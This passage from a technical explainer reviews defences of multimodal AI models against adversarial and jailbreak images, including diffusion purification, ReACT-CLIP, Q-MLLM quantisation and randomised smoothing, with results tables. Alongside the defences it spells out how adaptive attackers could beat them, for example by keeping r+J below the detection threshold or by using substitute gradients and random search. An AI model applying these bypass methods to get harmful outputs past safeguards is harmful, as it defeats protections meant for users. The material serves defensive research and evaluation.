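$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta$$

where $a$ sets how much of the image remains. With $a = 0.9$ and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness steps, compared with at most 4 for a perturbation of 4/255. A jailbreak image can contain changes of 64 steps, which this noise would not drown out. More noise would cover them, but the diffusion model would then have to invent more of the picture. A cleaned price tag might be perfectly legible and show the wrong price.

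Adding noise takes almost no time, but each denoising step runs a large network. MirrorCheck's image generator took about 5 seconds for 50 steps, so ten steps of a similar model would take roughly 1 second per image, or 28 hours of processor time for 100,000 images.

An adaptive attacker can compute gradients through the whole denoising process and average them with EOT. With ten denoising steps and ten random draws, every attack step needs gradients through a hundred runs of the diffusion model. This amount of computation deters some attackers, but it can also lead researchers to test purification with attacks that are too short. Malik and colleagues mention earlier work that used purification against jailbreak images on multimodal models, but their experiments cover only noise and prompts. Like a robust encoder, a purifier is unlikely to stop a harmful request written clearly across a picture.

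### ReACT-CLIP: correcting the embedding

A defence can also use noise to work out how an embedding should move. Two earlier methods, AOM and DefendCLIP, average the embeddings of several noisy copies to get an "anchor", then move the original embedding towards the anchor and slightly past it:

$$\tilde{f} = f + \alpha\,(f_{\text{anchor}} - f)$$

In the earlier cat and dog example, an attack moved a cat's embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). If the noisy copies average (0.7, 0.7), the anchor scores equally for both classes. With $\alpha = 2$, the formula moves the embedding twice the distance to the anchor, back to (0.6, 0.8), and CLIP classifies the image as a cat again.

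AOM and DefendCLIP use the same amount of noise for every image they correct. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found that stronger attacks need more noise, while too much noise spoils the correction of weaker ones. Their method estimates the right amount for each image. It adds weak noise to one copy and stronger noise to another, then measures how far each copy's embedding moves from the original's. If these distances are $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$, the relative drift is

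$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}$$

The method then sets the standard deviation of the anchor's noise to $0.03 + 0.042r$, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Distances of 0.20 and 0.26 give an $r$ of 0.3 and noise of about 11 brightness steps. Distances of 0.10 and 0.35 give an $r$ of 2.5 and noise of about 34 steps. Attacked embeddings look stable under the weak noise but not under the stronger noise, so the ratio is more informative than either distance alone.

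Correcting every image would damage some clean ones, so ReACT-CLIP corrects an embedding only if $r + J$ is at least 0.7. $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between CLIP's class probabilities for the image and for a slightly altered copy, and is zero if they are the same. In tests on images that CLIP had classified correctly, this rule left 95.4% of clean images uncorrected. It detected 93.2% of attacks at 1/255 and at least 99.7% at 4/255 and above.

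The table shows average accuracy on 12 datasets under ten-step PGD, with the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

| Budget | Original CLIP | FARE | AOM | DefendCLIP | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.52 | 54.41 | 50.60 | 62.70 | 65.38 |
| 1/255 | 3.40 | 22.83 | 55.86 | 47.42 | 58.47 |
| 4/255 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 49.62 | 46.85 | 61.04 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 30.83 | 28.14 | 59.92 |
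| 16/255 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 13.33 | 10.64 | 59.83 |

Most of the gain on strong attacks comes from adjusting the noise to each image. This change alone raised DefendCLIP's accuracy at 16/255 from 10.64% to 60.50%. The results were similar under C&W, AutoAttack and a 100-step PGD attack.

These are good results against an attacker who crafts images on ordinary CLIP and doesn't know about the defence, which is the setting Malik, Aremu and colleagues chose. They don't show that ReACT-CLIP is more robust than FARE, because the attacks on FARE in the table were apparently adapted to it. FARE's near-total collapse suggests that the tests attacked its weights directly, since images crafted on ordinary CLIP did no measurable harm when Schlarmann and colleagues used them against a LLaVA with FARE.

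The accuracy at larger budgets also shows the limits of the attack. ReACT-CLIP scores higher at 16/255 than at 1/255 because the weakest attacks sometimes go uncorrected. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 could therefore do slightly better by submitting the 1/255 images. An attacker who knew the defence could also add $r + J$ to the loss. Keeping that sum below 0.7 would switch off the correction, and keeping $r$ low would weaken it even if the rest of the defence worked.

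ReACT-CLIP would have to be modified to work with LLaVA. It corrects the single vector that summarises an image, whereas LLaVA uses 576 patch vectors, and $J$ requires a list of classes, which an open-ended question doesn't supply. The encoder would also have to run about four times for each image and ten more times for each correction.

### Replacing embeddings with entries from a codebook

Text is harder to attack than images partly because each token has to come from a fixed vocabulary. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Q-MLLM*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2026, gave images a similar vocabulary. Their model uses vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook:

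$$\tilde{h} = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_i \|h - e_i\|_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the original vector and the $e_i$ are the entries. An image passes through the model as follows:

1. CLIP produces 576 patch vectors and one summary vector, and a projection network translates them for the language model.
2. Software replaces the summary vector with the nearest of 128 entries. If that entry belongs mostly to a category of harmful pictures, such as weapons or pornography, the model refuses.
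3. Otherwise, software replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 entries, and the language model reads the result together with the text.

Quantisation replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, which can remove small shifts but enlarge some of the larger ones. Suppose a codebook has only two entries, (0, 1) and (1, 0). A clean vector at (0.3, 0.8) becomes (0, 1). An attack that moves it to (0.4, 0.7) has no effect, because the vector still becomes (0, 1). But if the attack moves it to (0.55, 0.5), the vector becomes (1, 0), which is a bigger change than the attack itself produced.

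Zhao and colleagues trained the codebooks and the projection network on LLaVA's image-caption pairs, then trained the language model on LLaVA's instructions and answers. Quantisation increased the total training time by less than 3% and the answering time by about 5%.

The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attacks that failed to produce a harmful answer.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Q-MLLM, 7 billion parameters |
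|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, 8/255 | 58.5 | 100 |
| ImgJP, 16/255 | 54.4 | 100 |
| ImgJP, no limit | 26.2 | 100 |
| VisualAdv, no limit | 50.0 | 97.5 |
| FigStep | 43.0 | 96.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8 | 96.5 |

Q-MLLM failed on one of the 40 VisualAdv prompts, and it answered that prompt harmfully even without an image. It refused every FigStep and MM-SafetyBench request when Zhao and colleagues presented them as text alone. Much of the success therefore comes from the language model's own refusals, which the quantised image mainly has to leave intact. Zhao and colleagues describe this language model as Llama 2 but cite Vicuna, the model in LLaVA-1.5. If it is Llama 2, its more extensive safety training explains part of the gap. A quantised version of InstructBLIP also improved, from an average of 51.9% to 95.9%, which is better evidence that the method itself helps.

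These tests cover only harmful answers. They don't show whether an attack could make Q-MLLM describe a train as a birthday cake.

Quantisation also discards a lot of detail. Each choice among 16,000 entries takes about 14 bits, so the language model receives the whole picture as roughly one kilobyte. Zhao and colleagues say the relative loss on standard benchmarks is below 5%, but the average score on the three parts of POPE fell by about 5.4%, from 83.3 to 78.9. Accuracy on science questions rose from 61.2% to 66.2%. Training on a newer dataset brought the POPE scores back to about LLaVA-1.5's level.

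### Has the defence only hidden the gradient?

Quantisation makes robustness hard to measure. While a vector stays closest to the same entry, small changes have no effect on the output, so the true gradient is zero. When the nearest entry changes, the output jumps and has no gradient. An attack such as PGD therefore gets no useful direction, even if a harmful image exists within the budget. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and Croce and Hein's overconfident classifier had it too.

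Suppose a score stays at 0 until a pixel has risen by three brightness steps, then jumps to 1. The slope at the starting point is zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixel. But any attacker who tries a change of three steps succeeds, so the model is no more stable than before.

Several attacks can check for gradient masking. An attacker can use a substitute gradient, which replaces the codebook's stepwise function with a smooth approximation when calculating a direction but keeps the real function when checking the result. The attacker can also search at random without gradients, or craft images on a similar model without the codebook and transfer them. If any of these attacks succeeds where PGD fails, PGD's failure was not evidence of robustness.

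Zhao and colleagues tested this less directly, by running ImgJP for 2,000 steps with one harmful request and plotting the attack's loss at three step sizes. On LLaVA-1.5, the loss fell below 50 within about 500 steps. On Q-MLLM with a step size of 1/255, it fell for about 250 steps, then levelled off. A step size of 4/255 produced larger changes, because it sometimes moved a vector to a new entry, but the loss again levelled off. Smaller steps achieved very little.

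The plots show that this attack got stuck, but they don't show whether a better one would. Zhao and colleagues argue that the protection comes from blocked gradients, which would worry anyone testing for gradient masking. They report no attack that deliberately uses a substitute gradient, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee robustness against random search.

Zhao and colleagues needed a substitute gradient to train the projection network through the codebook, and an attacker with the model's weights could use the same technique. Some approximate gradient may have reached the pixels in their test, since the loss fell during the first 250 steps and PGD would not have moved the image if the gradient had been exactly zero. If one did, the results would be better evidence of robustness than the description of blocked gradients suggests, but the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

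The perfect score against unlimited ImgJP attacks is another reason for caution. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a photograph into any picture, including one with visible text, and pictures with visible text sometimes got past Q-MLLM. The tests used different requests, so this doesn't prove that ImgJP missed a working image, but a stronger search would be worth running.

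### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Any test of a defence can miss a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by providing a proof that no attack within a certain distance of the original input can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

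The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the true chance of that answer is at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

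The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a round cloud of points. Suppose 99% of them get the answer "cat", and an attacker shifts the whole cloud to bring that share down to 50%. The shift is shortest when a flat boundary separates "cat" from every other answer and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. With 99% of the cloud on the "cat" side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. The share falls to 50% when the centre reaches the boundary, so the attacker has to shift the cloud at least that far, however the answers are arranged.

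The radius uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Changing every one by 4/255 gives a distance of

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

which is more than ten times the guaranteed radius. If the attacker changes every value equally, a radius of 0.58 covers less than 0.4 of a brightness step. It does cover a change of 4/255 to any 1,375 values, or about 458 whole pixels.

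More noise enlarges the radius but also makes the picture harder to recognise. A radius of 6.1 with $p = 0.99$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 times the full range from black to white. An ordinary encoder would give the right answer on fewer than 99% of such copies.

The operator also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. The table shows the best case, in which every copy gets the same answer, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9% confidence. The last column gives the largest change the guarantee covers when every pixel value changes by the same amount.

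| Noisy copies | Guaranteed radius | Brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Ten copies, the number ReACT-CLIP averages, would guarantee almost nothing. Running a small classifier on a thousand copies might be practical, but a multimodal model would have to process the image and generate an answer a thousand times.

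Free text is also difficult because correct captions rarely use the same words, so there is no obvious majority. The method works better for questions with a few fixed answers, such as "yes" or "no". An operator could also sort the model's replies into "complied" and "refused" and certify the majority label, provided the sorting rule is fixed in advance. The guarantee would then apply to the label, including any mistakes the rule makes. A majority for "refused" would protect users only if the system withheld the replies that complied.
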